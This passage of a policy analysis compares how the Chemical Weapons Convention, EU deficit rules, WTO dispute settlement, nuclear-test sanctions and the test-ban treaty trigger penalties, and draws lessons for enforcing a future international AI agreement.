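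The supermajority raised q, the chance that a penalty follows detection, in the condition for deterrence, p × q × L > G. But L, the loss from the penalty, was tiny, because Syria lost one vote out of 193 and its allies kept theirs. The suspension did not end the attacks. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW* reports that the new Syrian government's envoy to the OPCW said the last documented attack took place on 5 December 2024, days before President Bashar al-Assad fell.

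Under the Convention, a member that owes two full years of contributions automatically loses its vote unless the Conference makes an exception. Governments accepted an automatic penalty for a debt that anyone can check in the accounts, but they required two-thirds votes in two bodies to penalize a member for gassing civilians.

Syria got its rights back in July 2026. The new government had opened sites and records to inspectors, and in June it added facilities, munitions and storage sites to Syria's 2013 declaration. These additions confirmed that Assad's government had hidden part of its programme, which was one of the two grounds for the suspension, but they did not by themselves prove who had attacked Ltamenah.

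Under the Conference's rule, Syria could regain its rights only after the Director-General reported that it had completed every measure the Council demanded in 2020. Syria had not met this condition, and Abdulghany counts 19 of 26 issues still open in late June 2026. The members bypassed the rule with OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), a Conference decision that let the Council restore the rights based on any progress made. DW reported that the Council did so by consensus, on a proposal from 67 states.

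The members were right to relax the original condition, which would have kept penalising a cooperative government for what its predecessor had concealed. An AI agreement that ends a penalty only when the violator has met a fixed list of demands would need a similar exception. The Conference created the exception for Syria only after the problem arose, and stated that it set no precedent.

### What the majority depended on

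Russia had used its Security Council veto to end the investigation, but it had no veto in the Conference in The Hague, where every country's vote counted equally. The Conference could therefore restore the power to name attackers, and could also penalise Syria, if it won support, or at least abstentions, from countries aligned with neither side.

Of the 82 votes in favor in June 2018, 49 came from Europe, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. The other 33 came mostly from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, the Gulf and the Pacific islands, and included Nigeria, Mexico and Saudi Arabia. If all 33 had abstained, the proposal would have barely reached the required two-thirds, with 49 votes to 24. If one of the 33 had voted no and the rest had abstained, it would have failed.

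Syria also had little support. The Convention allowed it to vote on its own suspension in 2021, but only 14 other members joined it in voting against. Defeating the 87 votes in favour would have required 44 votes against, so 29 of the 34 members that abstained would have had to side with Syria.

The United States or China would have far more support than Syria did. If a dozen countries had an AI agreement with the same voting rule and all of them voted, five could block a penalty, so an accused United States would need only four allies. China might struggle to find four among the countries with advanced AI or chip industries, so it would probably see the rule as biased. As on the IAEA's Board, a heavier penalty would probably also turn some abstentions into votes against.

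A supermajority requirement protects reasonably well against one dishonest accuser, who would have to convince or pressure dozens of governments, but less well against a large bloc. Syria claimed that the sponsors of the 2018 decision had used threats and intimidation to pass it. China's *Explanation of Vote on the Draft Decision* (2020) complains that the sponsors forced the decision through by a vote, although the Convention provides for a vote when consensus fails.

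Members of the OPCW have been willing to act against a great power when they had little to lose. Russia lost its Council seat in 2023 by a single vote and has failed to regain it since, receiving only 46 votes in November 2026, according to TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*. Russia's ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained there that countries with shared military and political interests now hold more than a third of the Council. Russia has an obvious interest in saying so, but any 14 members voting together can keep the others from reaching the required 28 votes. If the next accused state belonged to that bloc, its allies could protect it in the Council as effectively as a veto would.

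### Inspections that one party can demand

The same treaty contains a second design, which comes much closer to a single-party trigger. It starts an inspection and leaves the penalty to a later vote. Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives every party the right to a challenge inspection at any location in another party's territory. The procedure has five stages:

1. The accuser sends its request to the Council and the Director-General, with the location and the information behind its suspicion.
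2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention, and only by three quarters of all its members.
3. The accused state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land, and must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival.
4. If the two sides disagree about the boundary of the site, they have up to 72 more hours to negotiate. After that, the boundary proposed by the accused applies, provided it encloses the whole area the accuser named.
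5. The inspectors report the facts. The Council then reviews whether there was a violation and whether the accuser abused its right.

Stage two is a reverse vote, in which the inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the Council's 41 members vote to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If both have seats on the Council, the inspection goes ahead as long as nine of the other members don't vote against it, even if they are absent. In the MIRI draft, by contrast, the United States and China must both approve a challenge inspection. If that draft adopted the Article IX rule, a complaint between the two would leave nobody on its two-member Council eligible to vote, so the inspection would always go ahead.

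The provisions against abuse are mild. Parties must refrain from unfounded requests, and if the Council concludes that an accuser abused the procedure, it considers whether that state should pay any of the costs but need not require payment. Paying for an inspection would hardly deter a government that hoped to learn about a rival's data centre or disrupt its work. The accused state's better protection is its right to shield sensitive equipment and information unrelated to the suspected violation. No citizen of either state may serve on the inspection team, and the accused may refuse an observer sent by the accuser.

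No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997. Syria's record is evidence against the hopeful explanation that the threat of inspection keeps every party in compliance, and so is the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in March 2018. Britain blamed Russia for that attack but did not request an inspection of any Russian site.

A more convincing explanation is that the accuser risks too much for what it would gain. It has to reveal what it knows, which may expose its intelligence sources. If the accused state uses all the time allowed, it has at least five days between the notice and the final boundary, and may be able to remove or disguise evidence. If the inspectors then find nothing, they embarrass the accuser and help clear the suspect. The accused can also demand an inspection in return. Even a successful inspection leads only to a Council review, where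 the accuser still needs 28 votes.

The procedure was also less needed in Syria because OPCW staff were already investigating the attacks. The main dispute was over who had carried them out, which a visit to a suspected weapons store might not have settled. With no cases to compare, nobody can say how much each reason contributed to the procedure's disuse. That disuse also discourages governments from filing a request, because the first one in nearly thirty years would be an extraordinary accusation.

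The record gives little support to the fear that governments would flood each other with frivolous inspection requests. But the consequences that deter dishonest accusations seem to have deterred honest ones too. An AI agreement could reduce those consequences by giving each party a few inspections a year to use routinely, so that a request would not imply an accusation. Under another proposal, unusual readings from monitored compute would trigger an inspection, so that no government would have to request it.

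AI inspectors would also need stronger powers to check people and vehicles leaving a site. Under the Convention, challenge inspectors may check departing commercial vehicles, but not staff or their private cars. This exemption matters less at a chemical weapons plant, where the equipment is too large to hide in a pocket, than at an AI site, where an employee could carry out a finished model on a small drive.

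## European deficit rules and the WTO: the penalty proceeds unless enough members object

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a reverse vote, in which an action proceeds unless enough members object, only for challenge inspections. The European Union has used one for fines since 2011, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) has used one for trade penalties since 1995. Both adopted it because the accused member and its supporters had been able to block penalties under the old rules.

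### Ministers spare France and Germany

EU members are supposed to keep their annual budget deficits below 3% of GDP and their public debt below 60%. Under the excessive deficit procedure, the European Commission, the EU's executive, examines each country's budget and recommends what to do, and the member states' finance ministers vote on the recommendation. The ministers first find that a deficit is excessive and set a deadline for correcting it. If the country does too little, they can formally find this, specify measures it must take and eventually fine it.

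By late 2003 France and Germany had missed their deadlines. The Commission asked the ministers to find that neither country had taken adequate measures and to give both notice, the last step before a fine. When the ministers voted on 25 November, the proposals fell short of the required majority. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* points out that the other ministers were not neutral either, because their own countries might one day face the same procedure.

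The ministers then adopted conclusions that suspended both procedures for as long as France and Germany kept their own promises. The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the conclusions (*Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04*, 2004). It found that the ministers had changed their earlier recommendations without a proposal from the Commission and had suspended the procedure on grounds that the rules did not allow. But the court would not review the failed vote. It held that when a proposal falls short of the required majority, there is no decision to annul, and the procedure may remain on hold.

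The ministers could therefore no longer excuse a violator in writing, but they could still excuse one by not voting against it. Daniel Gros, director of a research centre in Brussels, told VOA at the time that the ministers still made the final decision on fines.

### The reversal of 2011

During the euro debt crisis, the EU reversed the vote on fines for countries that use the euro. *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) sets out the procedure:

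1. The ministers find that a country has not taken effective action to correct its deficit.
2. The country has 10 days to ask the Commission, with reasons, to reduce or cancel the fine.
3. Within 20 days of the finding, the Commission must recommend a fine of 0.2% of the country's GDP. It may recommend a smaller fine or none if the country has asked for this or if economic circumstances are exceptional.
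4. The ministers have 10 days to reject the recommendation by a qualified majority. Otherwise it takes effect.

A qualified majority here means at least 55% of the voting countries, with at least 65% of their combined population. Only euro countries vote, and the country facing the fine does not. France, Germany and any third voting country have enough people between them to stop the others from rejecting a fine on another country. If the fine needed a qualified majority in favour, the same three could block it.

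The reversal does not cover the first step. Ministers still have to vote for the finding, which is one of the two proposals that failed in 2003. In a separate treaty of 2012, euro governments promised to support the Commission at such steps unless a qualified majority of them is opposed. That brings the first step closer to being automatic, but a promise to vote a certain way is weaker than a rule that requires no vote.

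The regulation also lets the Commission recommend a milder penalty earlier in serious cases. The country deposits 0.2% of its GDP with the Commission and earns no interest. It gets the money back if it corrects the deficit; otherwise the deposit becomes the fine. A government that is unfairly required to make the deposit loses only some interest.

### Portugal and Spain in 2016

The new rule had its first serious test on 12 July 2016, when the ministers found that Portugal and Spain had not taken effective action. According to the European Commission's *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016), this finding legally obliged the Commission to propose fines. Portugal's would have been €358,738,200. On 27 July the Commission recommended that the ministers cancel both fines.

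In its formal decision on Portugal, *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017), the Council of the European Union rejected several of the arguments for leniency. It found no severe downturn, because Portugal's economy had been recovering since 2013, and no other exceptional circumstance. Portugal had argued that a fine would make it harder to reduce the deficit, but the Council considered a fine of 0.2% of GDP small enough to be compatible with reducing it. The Council cancelled the fine anyway, citing the large cuts Portugal had made before 2014 and its promises for 2016 and 2017.

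The Commission's proposal to cancel Portugal's fine took effect automatically when the ministers' deadline passed at midnight on 8 August without a qualified majority against it, as The Portugal News (2016) reported. The procedure was meant to stop lenient ministers from blocking fines, but here it meant that a minister who wanted Portugal to pay would have needed a qualified majority to amend the proposal.

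### Whether anyone has paid

No country had paid a fine for an excessive deficit by late November 2026. In 2024 TRT World's *EU rebukes France for breaching bloc's budget rules* reported that the Commission had never levied one, because it feared the political consequences and the damage to the country's economy.

Bulgaria, which uses the euro, may become the first to pay. The ministers opened a procedure against it on 10 July 2026 and told it to limit net spending growth to 4.2% that year. The Commission now expects growth of 10.7%, according to Fakti's *EC requests a sanction of up to €25 million for Bulgaria* (2026). On 24 November the Commission asked the ministers to find that Bulgaria had not taken effective action. They are due to decide on 11 December. If they agree, a fine of up to 0.02% of GDP will follow, as the economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said in BNT's *European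 Commission Recommended that Bulgaria Be Fined for Non-Compliance* (2026).

The maximum fine is now a tenth of what it was in 2016. For Bulgaria it is about €25 million, less than a hundredth of the excess spending, which the Commission puts at 2.3% of GDP. A smaller fine is easier to propose but deters less. In the condition for deterrence, p × q × L > G, if the penalty L falls to a tenth, then q, the chance that a penalty follows detection, has to rise tenfold to keep the same deterrent effect. Bulgaria could also lose access to some EU funds, which may worry its government more.

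Separate fines for false statistics have a better record, although the ministers have to vote for them in the ordinary way. Parltrack, a database of EU legislation, records that the Commission investigated Spain's deficit figures in 2014. The ministers fined Spain about €19 million the following year. Anyone can check whether a government reported its spending correctly, and other governments have little reason to defend one that did not, while a country that overspends in a recession gets more sympathy. Under an AI agreement, it might likewise be easier to penalize a false declaration of computing capacity than a training run whose purpose is in dispute.

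### Whether the reluctance moved to the Commission

The European cases suggest that a reverse vote moves the reluctance to punish from those who vote to those who propose. In the deficit procedure, q is the product of three chances:

q = f × r × s

where f is the chance that the ministers make the finding, r the chance that the Commission then recommends a fine, and s the chance that the ministers let the fine stand. In 2003 the case ended at f, and in 2016 at r. The reform of 2011 reversed the vote only at s. It also obliged the Commission to recommend a fine, which should have raised r, but it let the Commission recommend cancelling the fine as well. Nobody has tested s on an actual fine because the Commission has never sent the ministers one.

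The Commission has reasons to hesitate, since each government nominates one of its members and it needs the large countries' support for most of what it does. On the day it moved against Bulgaria, it gave France and Belgium the benefit of the doubt, although both have deficits above 5% of GDP and debts above 110%, according to Notizie.it's *Ue, Bulgaria e Ungheria bocciate sui conti pubblici* (2026). Dombrovskis called Germany, which also risks breaking its spending limit, a "close call". Bulgaria's debt will be about 33% of GDP. Its prime minister, Roumen Radev, called his country's treatment unfair because other countries under the procedure are also failing to reduce their deficits, according to The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026).

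The Commission's choices can be defended. The main test under the current rules is whether a government keeps to its agreed spending path, and Bulgaria left its path by far more than Germany did. France had at least drafted a budget that the Commission could accept. The pattern is consistent with the Commission being lenient towards large countries, but one round of decisions cannot prove it.

The ministers were still reluctant to punish in 2016. They could have restored the fines by amending the Commission's proposal, but they let the deadline pass. Portugal and Spain probably escaped because the Commission had become reluctant too, and hardly anyone wanted to punish them. A reverse vote helps much less when the majority is unwilling to punish a violator than when a minority is shielding it from a willing majority.

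### How the WTO took away the loser's veto

Before 1995, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a panel of experts judged complaints between countries, but its report became binding only if every member accepted it. The losing country could therefore block the report, and it could also block the winner from retaliating.

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* reversed the role of consensus. Members once needed a consensus to set up a panel, adopt its report or authorise retaliation, and now they need one to stop any of these steps. Consensus exists when no member present at the meeting formally objects. The country that brought the complaint can always object, so in practice the other members cannot vote its complaint down.

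A dispute between Brazil and the United States is now at the first of these steps. Brazil asked for a panel on 24 November 2026 to examine American duties of 25% and 12.5% on its goods, and the United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil repeats its request at a later meeting, the United States cannot block it alone, because the members must set up the panel unless all of them, including Brazil, agree not to. If the two countries cannot agree on the three panellists within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to appoint them, so the United States cannot stop the case by rejecting every name.

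A panel normally takes six months. The members then adopt its report within 60 days of receiving it, unless they all object or one side appeals, according to WTO Center's *The legal text of WTO dispute settlement*. If the United States lost, it would get a reasonable period to change its duties, normally no more than 15 months. Brazil could ask for permission to retaliate only if the United States missed that deadline. Retaliation would usually mean raising tariffs on American goods.

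Retaliation must be equivalent to the harm. If the accused thinks the accuser is asking for too much, an arbitrator, usually the original panel, sets the amount within about 60 days. The arbitrator compares actual trade with an estimate of what it would have been without the violation. Suppose Brazil sells $4 billion of goods a year to the United States with the duties in place and would sell $5 billion without them. Brazil could reduce American exports by about $1 billion a year, even if it had asked for $3 billion. The arbitrator's figure is final, but Brazil chooses which products to target and can pick those whose makers have influence in Washington.

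These rules protect well against a wrongful trigger. An accuser needs no allies, but it has to convince independent panellists first, and it cannot use a small violation as an excuse for a large penalty. France was in a stronger position under the Iran snapback because it could restore the sanctions without convincing anyone.

WTO penalties deter violations less well. Including 60 days for the initial talks, the steps above take about 27 months even without an appeal, and retaliation does not make up for trade lost in that time. A government can break the rules for two years, drop the offending measure at the last moment and face no penalty. Retaliation also works better for large economies, because a small country's tariffs hardly affect a big one.

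### Appeals to a court without judges

The losing side may appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case. WTO members fill those seats by ordinary consensus, so a single objection blocks an appointment. The United States began to object to every new appointment, and in December 2019 the Appellate Body was left with too few members to hear new appeals. It has had no members since late 2020. Both the Trump and Biden administrations continued to block appointments.

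The United States argues that the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to, and it lists 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The body's judges could overrule the United States, but by blocking appointments, it could stop them without leaving the WTO or openly defying a ruling. On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies. The United States again blocked the proposal, which was the 102nd of its kind.

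A losing country can still appeal, and the members cannot adopt the panel's report until the appeal is over. Because there is nobody to hear the appeal, it never ends. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. It gives the loser back the veto that the 1995 reform took away, even though the reverse vote on rulings is still in force. If Brazil won its case, the United States could use such an appeal to escape the ruling.

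Jorge Castro, the WTO's legal director, said in Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) that there had been 25 such appeals by September 2026, four of them in the past year. Many countries choose not to appeal this way. In the two years to March 2026, members adopted five panel reports without an appeal and settled eight other disputes themselves, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. China and Türkiye have repeatedly asked members to postpone adopting a report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles, most recently until 17 December, while they negotiate. The report seems to give them a reason to negotiate even though either side could still appeal it into the void.

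Sixty-one members have also joined an interim arrangement in which arbitrators hear appeals between them, and they promise not to appeal into the void against each other. Arbitrators had resolved two appeals under the arrangement by March 2026. The United States, which caused the problem, has not joined, so the arrangement does not cover its disputes. WTO members are discussing a simpler repair, which is to make panel reports final, but Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported that the WTO General Council's October 2026 meeting ended without decisions on reform.

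The drafters could have prevented this, because they had already solved the same problem for panels by letting the Director-General appoint members when the parties could not agree. An AI agreement should have a similar default for every office that a penalty depends on. Judges could stay on until someone replaces them, or a ruling could become final if no appeal body hears the case within 30 days. The UN's revived sanctions committee for Iran, which could not agree on a chair, also needed such a rule.

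Closing every gap in an AI agreement might lead a great power to leave it or never join. The United States has stayed in the WTO, perhaps partly because it can block rulings it finds intolerable. But letting any member escape a ruling after losing a case is very generous. The parties could instead let a member suspend its participation openly, with an immediate loss of benefits such as shared models or chip deliveries.

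### Reverse votes in an AI agreement

Suppose again that twelve countries have an AI agreement and that the accused country may not vote in its own case. That leaves eleven voters, including the accuser, so a two-thirds majority requires eight votes.

| Rule | Votes that decide | Fewest who can block the penalty | Fewest who can make it go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary two-thirds vote | 8 to start it | 4 | 8 |
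| Reverse two-thirds vote | 8 to stop it | 8 | 4 |
| Reverse consensus | 11 to stop it | 11 | 1 |

Under reverse consensus, a penalty proceeds unless every member objects, so the accuser can secure it alone. This is tolerable at the WTO because a panel rules first, but without an independent ruling, any single member could trigger a penalty. Under a reverse two-thirds vote, the accuser needs three other members who refuse to block the penalty. That gives some protection against a wrongful trigger, though the United States, for example, could probably find three such allies even if its evidence was bad.

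A reverse vote also makes abstentions count in favor of the penalty. When the chemical weapons treaty's members suspended Syria's rights, 34 of them abstained, and many governments would probably do the same if the accused were the United States or China. Under a reverse vote, they could let the penalty proceed and still tell the accused that they never voted against it. The accused would respond by demanding that its trading partners vote to stop the penalty, so some of them could no longer stay out of the dispute. But it would have to persuade eight governments to vote its way, whereas under an ordinary vote it would need only four to withhold their votes.

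The European experience suggests that who proposes the penalty matters more than the exact majority needed to block it. An AI verification body that depended on Washington and Beijing for money and access would have more to fear from them than the Commission has from Paris. The treaty could limit the body's discretion by requiring it to propose the penalty whenever inspectors record certain facts, such as an undeclared cluster of chips, and by denying it the power to recommend cancellation, which the Commission used to spare Portugal and Spain. But without that power, the body could not spare a violator that confessed, as Libya did.

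Fines and tariffs suit a reverse vote because governments can set them at any size and undo them later. If the ministers fine Portugal by mistake, they can refund the money. An exporter can also withhold any share of a chip order, but this is less reversible because a company that goes without chips for a year may lose its place in the market. A shutdown of running data centres is harder to apply in part and harder to reverse. An AI agreement could let small penalties begin by default and keep a stricter rule for large ones.

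The WTO's way of setting the size of a penalty would be hard to copy. An arbitrator can estimate lost exports from trade statistics, but there is no comparable record of the danger a forbidden training run creates. The parties would have to agree on a scale beforehand, such as a set number of chips withheld for each 10²⁴ FLOP above the cap. The WTO's standard of equivalence would also set the penalty too low if a lead in AI were worth more to the violator than the harm an arbitrator could prove.

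The greatest difference between these systems and an AI agreement is the effect of delay. When a trade ruling comes late, exporters have lost money, but the duty can still be removed and trade can resume. A WTO case can take 27 months without an appeal. In that time, 40,000 H100 chips could finish 11 consecutive training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the finished models would still exist after the ruling. Even the EU's 10-day period for rejecting a fine would be long if a dangerous run were nearly complete.

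A deposit like the European one is a partial answer. Each party could place money with a neutral bank when it joins, and a formal complaint backed by specified evidence would freeze the accused country's deposit at once, unless enough members objected. The hearing would come afterwards, and an innocent country would get its money back with interest. The scheme would need no customs officers and no help from the accused country's trading partners. But freezing the money would not shut down any chips. At the European rate of 0.2% of GDP, the American deposit would be roughly $60 billion, which a government might willingly give up for a decisive lead in AI.

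## Nuclear tests and missile launches: penalties tied to an observable event

Nuclear tests and missile launches leave less room for dispute than Portugal's efforts to cut its deficit, which EU ministers could argue about for months. Seismometers in other countries record a nuclear explosion, and radar and satellites detect a long-range missile within minutes. If an automatic penalty needed only a clear fact, the rules on these events should provide working examples.

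### The Glenn Amendment

In 1977 the United States Congress adopted the Glenn Amendment, which requires the president to impose sanctions on countries that newly test nuclear devices. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions* describes the version in force in 1998, which required the president to act once he determined that a country was not a recognised nuclear-weapon state and had received or detonated a nuclear explosive device.

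Congress defined these terms to leave little room for judgement. A country is a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a device before 1967, which excludes India and Pakistan however many weapons they own. A device qualifies if its design would instantly release an amount of nuclear energy greater than the energy released by exploding a pound of TNT. The purpose of the explosion makes no difference. India called its 1974 test "peaceful" (Acronym Institute, *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 1997), but the test would still have counted under this definition.

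Even so, the sanctions are triggered by the president's written determination, not the explosion, and the law sets no deadline for that determination. Once he makes it, he must impose the sanctions "forthwith". He can delay them once, for up to 30 days of a congressional session, by certifying that immediate sanctions would harm national security. During that time, Congress can use a fast procedure to let him waive them. The 1998 version gave him no power to waive them on his own and had no provision for ending them.

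India announced three underground tests on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May. In Congress, the non-proliferation advocate Edward Markey and Dan Burton, a frequent critic of India, both demanded immediate sanctions, according to Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat*. President Clinton signed the determination on 13 May. Pakistan announced five tests on 28 May and a sixth on 30 May, and Clinton signed an identical determination on 30 May. He did not use the 30-day delay in either case. The European snapback against Iran, by comparison, took 30 days from the notification.

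Clinton could act so quickly partly because both governments had announced their tests. If a friendly state had denied a small explosion, a president who wanted to protect that state could have blocked the trigger by continually asking for more analysis, since nothing obliged him to reach a conclusion. Wrongly triggering the penalties would have been harder, because seismologists around the world could contradict a president who invented an explosion.

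### Five weeks to work out the penalty

The sanctions ended American aid, apart from food and humanitarian help, and stopped arms sales and military financing. They also cut off government credit and loan guarantees, barred American banks from lending to the two governments, and restricted exports of sensitive technology. The United States had to oppose loans to both countries from bodies such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The military sanctions affected Pakistan less because an earlier law already denied it much American equipment.

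Congress had fixed this list in advance, but no president had used the amendment before and no agency had written rules for applying it. Exporters received interim guidance on 28 May and 3 June but were still unsure which goods and buyers the export ban covered. The administration announced its full plan on 18 June, 36 days after Clinton had sanctioned India. Regulators had particular trouble with the ban on bank loans, partly because the Indian government was deeply involved in the country's banking system.

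Other governments increased the effect of the American penalties. The United States could not block World Bank loans by itself, but it persuaded the G8, a group of large economies, to postpone loans to India and Pakistan for anything beyond basic human needs. That agreement took separate diplomacy, since no American law could have triggered it.

### How Congress and two presidents loosened the sanctions

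| Date | Step | Days since India's first test |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 1998 | Clinton sanctions India | 2 |
| 14 July 1998 | Congress exempts farm credits | 64 |
| 21 October 1998 | Congress allows waivers for one year | 163 |
| 1 December 1998 | Clinton waives many economic sanctions | 204 |
| 27 October 1999 | Clinton uses a new power to waive without a time limit | 534 |
| 22 September 2001 | President Bush waives what remains | 1,230 |

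American farmers got the first exemption. The ban on government credit covered the loan programmes that helped foreign buyers pay for American crops, and Pakistan was about to buy 365,000 tonnes of wheat. Congress exempted these programmes on 14 July, a day before Pakistan stopped taking offers. Members of Congress had demanded the sanctions in May, but they did not want American farmers to lose the sale.

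The administration also interpreted the law's wording loosely. The law required it to oppose IMF loans, and Pakistan needed one. In July officials said the United States would abstain when the IMF's board voted, and argued that abstaining satisfied the duty to oppose.

The waivers of December 1998 had a better justification. Clinton said he was granting them because India and Pakistan had made commitments about further testing. Under the original law, he could not have offered relief in return, since he could neither suspend nor end the sanctions. Congress left the military restrictions in place and limited the waiver to one year, so the administration still had something to bargain with.

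In October 1999 Congress made permanent the president's power to waive the sanctions on India and Pakistan. To lift any of the military and export restrictions, the president had to certify that national security justified it. Under the text that Justia publishes, every waiver lapses if the country tests again. A new test can therefore bring the penalties back after any waiver, whereas France, Germany and the United Kingdom could use the Iran snapback only once.

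By August 2001 the Bush administration and several members of Congress wanted to lift the remaining sanctions, mainly for India's sake. After the attacks of 11 September, the United States was preparing for war in Afghanistan, which borders Pakistan. On 22 September Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on India and Pakistan, although neither had given up its weapons. Pakistan remained under separate restrictions, including an aid ban that followed its military coup in 1999.

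The amendment did not deter either country. In the condition for deterrence, p × q × L > G, the chance of detection (p) and the chance that a penalty follows (q) were both close to one, since both governments intended to announce their tests. Pakistan tested fifteen days after Clinton had sanctioned India for testing, so it knew what to expect and must have valued the test (G) more than it feared the loss (L). It also had some reason to think the loss would be temporary, because American aid to Pakistan between 1982 and 1990 had depended on presidential waivers, as the Arms Control Association notes. The law may still have discouraged other governments from testing, but the absence of a test doesn't show why a government held back.

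### North Korea and the promise of Resolution 2397

In December 2017, a month after North Korea launched a ballistic missile, the UN Security Council tied a penalty to further nuclear tests and missile launches. Its *Resolution 2397* (2017) limited deliveries to North Korea to 4 million barrels of crude oil and 500,000 barrels of refined products a year. Under the resolution, if North Korea conducted another nuclear test, or launched a missile that had intercontinental range or would help it develop that range, the Council "will take action to restrict further" the country's petroleum supply.

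This wording specifies the event and the kind of penalty, but not the amount or date. It commits the Council to decide on the penalty later, so imposing it still required a new resolution with nine votes and no veto.

The same resolution contains a limit that does take effect without a vote. When reported deliveries of refined products reach 475,000 barrels, 95% of the yearly cap, an official of the sanctions committee must tell all UN members to stop supplying them for the rest of the year. This resembles a technical tripwire and has the same weakness, because the total comes from the suppliers' own monthly reports. In the resolution, the Council also noted that North Korea was obtaining petroleum illegally through ship-to-ship transfers at sea. Nobody reports those barrels, so they do not count toward the cutoff.

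North Korea resumed its long-range launches in 2022. The Council discussed the 24 March launch the next day. The United States said it would propose new sanctions, and circulated a draft to all members on 12 April. Its first version would have halved the oil caps. Some members objected that North Korea already received less oil than it needed, and that a deep cut would hurt the population more than the missile programme. The United States reduced the cut to 25%, according to What's In Blue's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2022), a commentary on the Council's work. The new caps would have been 3 million barrels of crude and 375,000 of refined products.

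North Korea launched three more missiles on 25 May, at least one of them intercontinental. The Council voted the next day, 63 days after the March launch. Thirteen members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed the draft. FOX 29's *China and Russia veto new UN sanctions on North Korea* (2022) called this the first serious division among the five permanent members over sanctions on North Korea. All five had supported the 2017 promise.

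Sources disagreed even about the number of launches. The American ambassador said North Korea had tested six intercontinental missiles that year, whereas What's In Blue counted two. The difference did not matter, because one launch was enough under the resolution and neither China nor Russia denied that one had taken place.

Russia and China objected to the penalty instead. Russia's ambassador called further sanctions a dead end and said it was irresponsible to propose them during North Korea's COVID-19 outbreak. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, blamed the tension on the United States' failure to respond to North Korean concessions in 2018. He acknowledged the American argument that earlier resolutions required action, but said the kind of action "should be decided through consultations, not dictated by a single member", according to the record of the UN Security Council's *9048th meeting*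 (2022).

Zhang's reply only partly fits the text. The Council had already decided in 2017 that the action would concern petroleum, and had left open only how much to cut and when. China and Russia wanted a presidential statement, a formal declaration that would not have restricted any oil. But the American draft went well beyond petroleum. It would also have banned tobacco deliveries to North Korea, extended the missile ban to cruise missiles and sanctioned a group of hackers, which gave its opponents more to object to. A draft limited to the oil caps would have been a fairer test of the promise, though it would probably have failed too, since both countries had opposed new sanctions from the first round of talks.

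In 2017 the Council could have made the penalty automatic, for example by deciding that the caps would fall by a quarter 30 days after a launch unless it voted otherwise. Resolution 2231 had similarly provided for sanctions on Iran to return by default. Someone would still have had to certify the launch, but that would have been much easier than persuading China and Russia to vote for new sanctions. China and Russia might not have accepted such a clause, and the loose wording may have helped win their votes.

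In April 2022, the General Assembly adopted a rule that it must debate any veto within ten working days. This was the first veto to which the rule applied. China and Russia had to defend themselves before the wider membership, but the oil caps did not change.

### The test ban treaty leaves the conclusions to states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, completed in 1996, includes a worldwide network of instruments. Its negotiators could have connected this network to a penalty but did not. The treaty takes full legal effect only after certain named states ratify it, and not all of them had done so by 2009, according to *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009). Its inspection rules are therefore better evidence of what governments were willing to sign than of how the procedure works in practice.

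The network detects vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and very low-pitched sounds in the air, and it samples the air for radioactive particles. Host countries own and run the stations. A data centre in Vienna collects and analyses the readings and gives every party the raw data and its reports, from which each government draws its own conclusion. *Article IV*, a Federation of American Scientists analysis of the treaty's text, points out that the staff are not allowed to say whether a country has broken the treaty.

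A government that suspects a test can request an on-site inspection. Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) gives the steps:

1. The accuser sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General, with evidence from the network, its own intelligence or both.
2. The Director-General passes the request to the accused state within six hours and asks for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours.
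3. The Council decides within 96 hours of receiving the request. At least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour.
4. Inspectors arrive within six days and report on their progress within 25 days of the Council's approval. They then continue unless a majority of all Council members votes to stop them.

Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. An inspection needs 30 votes in favor, so if both sit on the Council, 20 of the remaining 49 members can block it by abstaining or voting against it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's Council votes to stop it. Some negotiators of the test ban wanted a similar rule, which they called a "red light". Others wanted a "green light", which would require the Council to approve each inspection, and some of them asked for a two-thirds majority. The 30-vote requirement was a compromise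 that let them finish the treaty. The fourth step gave the red-light side a vote of the kind it wanted once inspectors were on the ground, with the inspection continuing unless the Council votes to stop it.

Several disputes in the negotiations help explain why governments kept the judgement for themselves. Someone has to decide whether a signal came from a bomb or an earthquake, which was also an issue in the 1963 talks. After an explosion in the open ocean, someone must also work out who was responsible. The treaty allows inspections on the high seas for this reason, and inspectors are supposed to gather facts that may help identify the violator.

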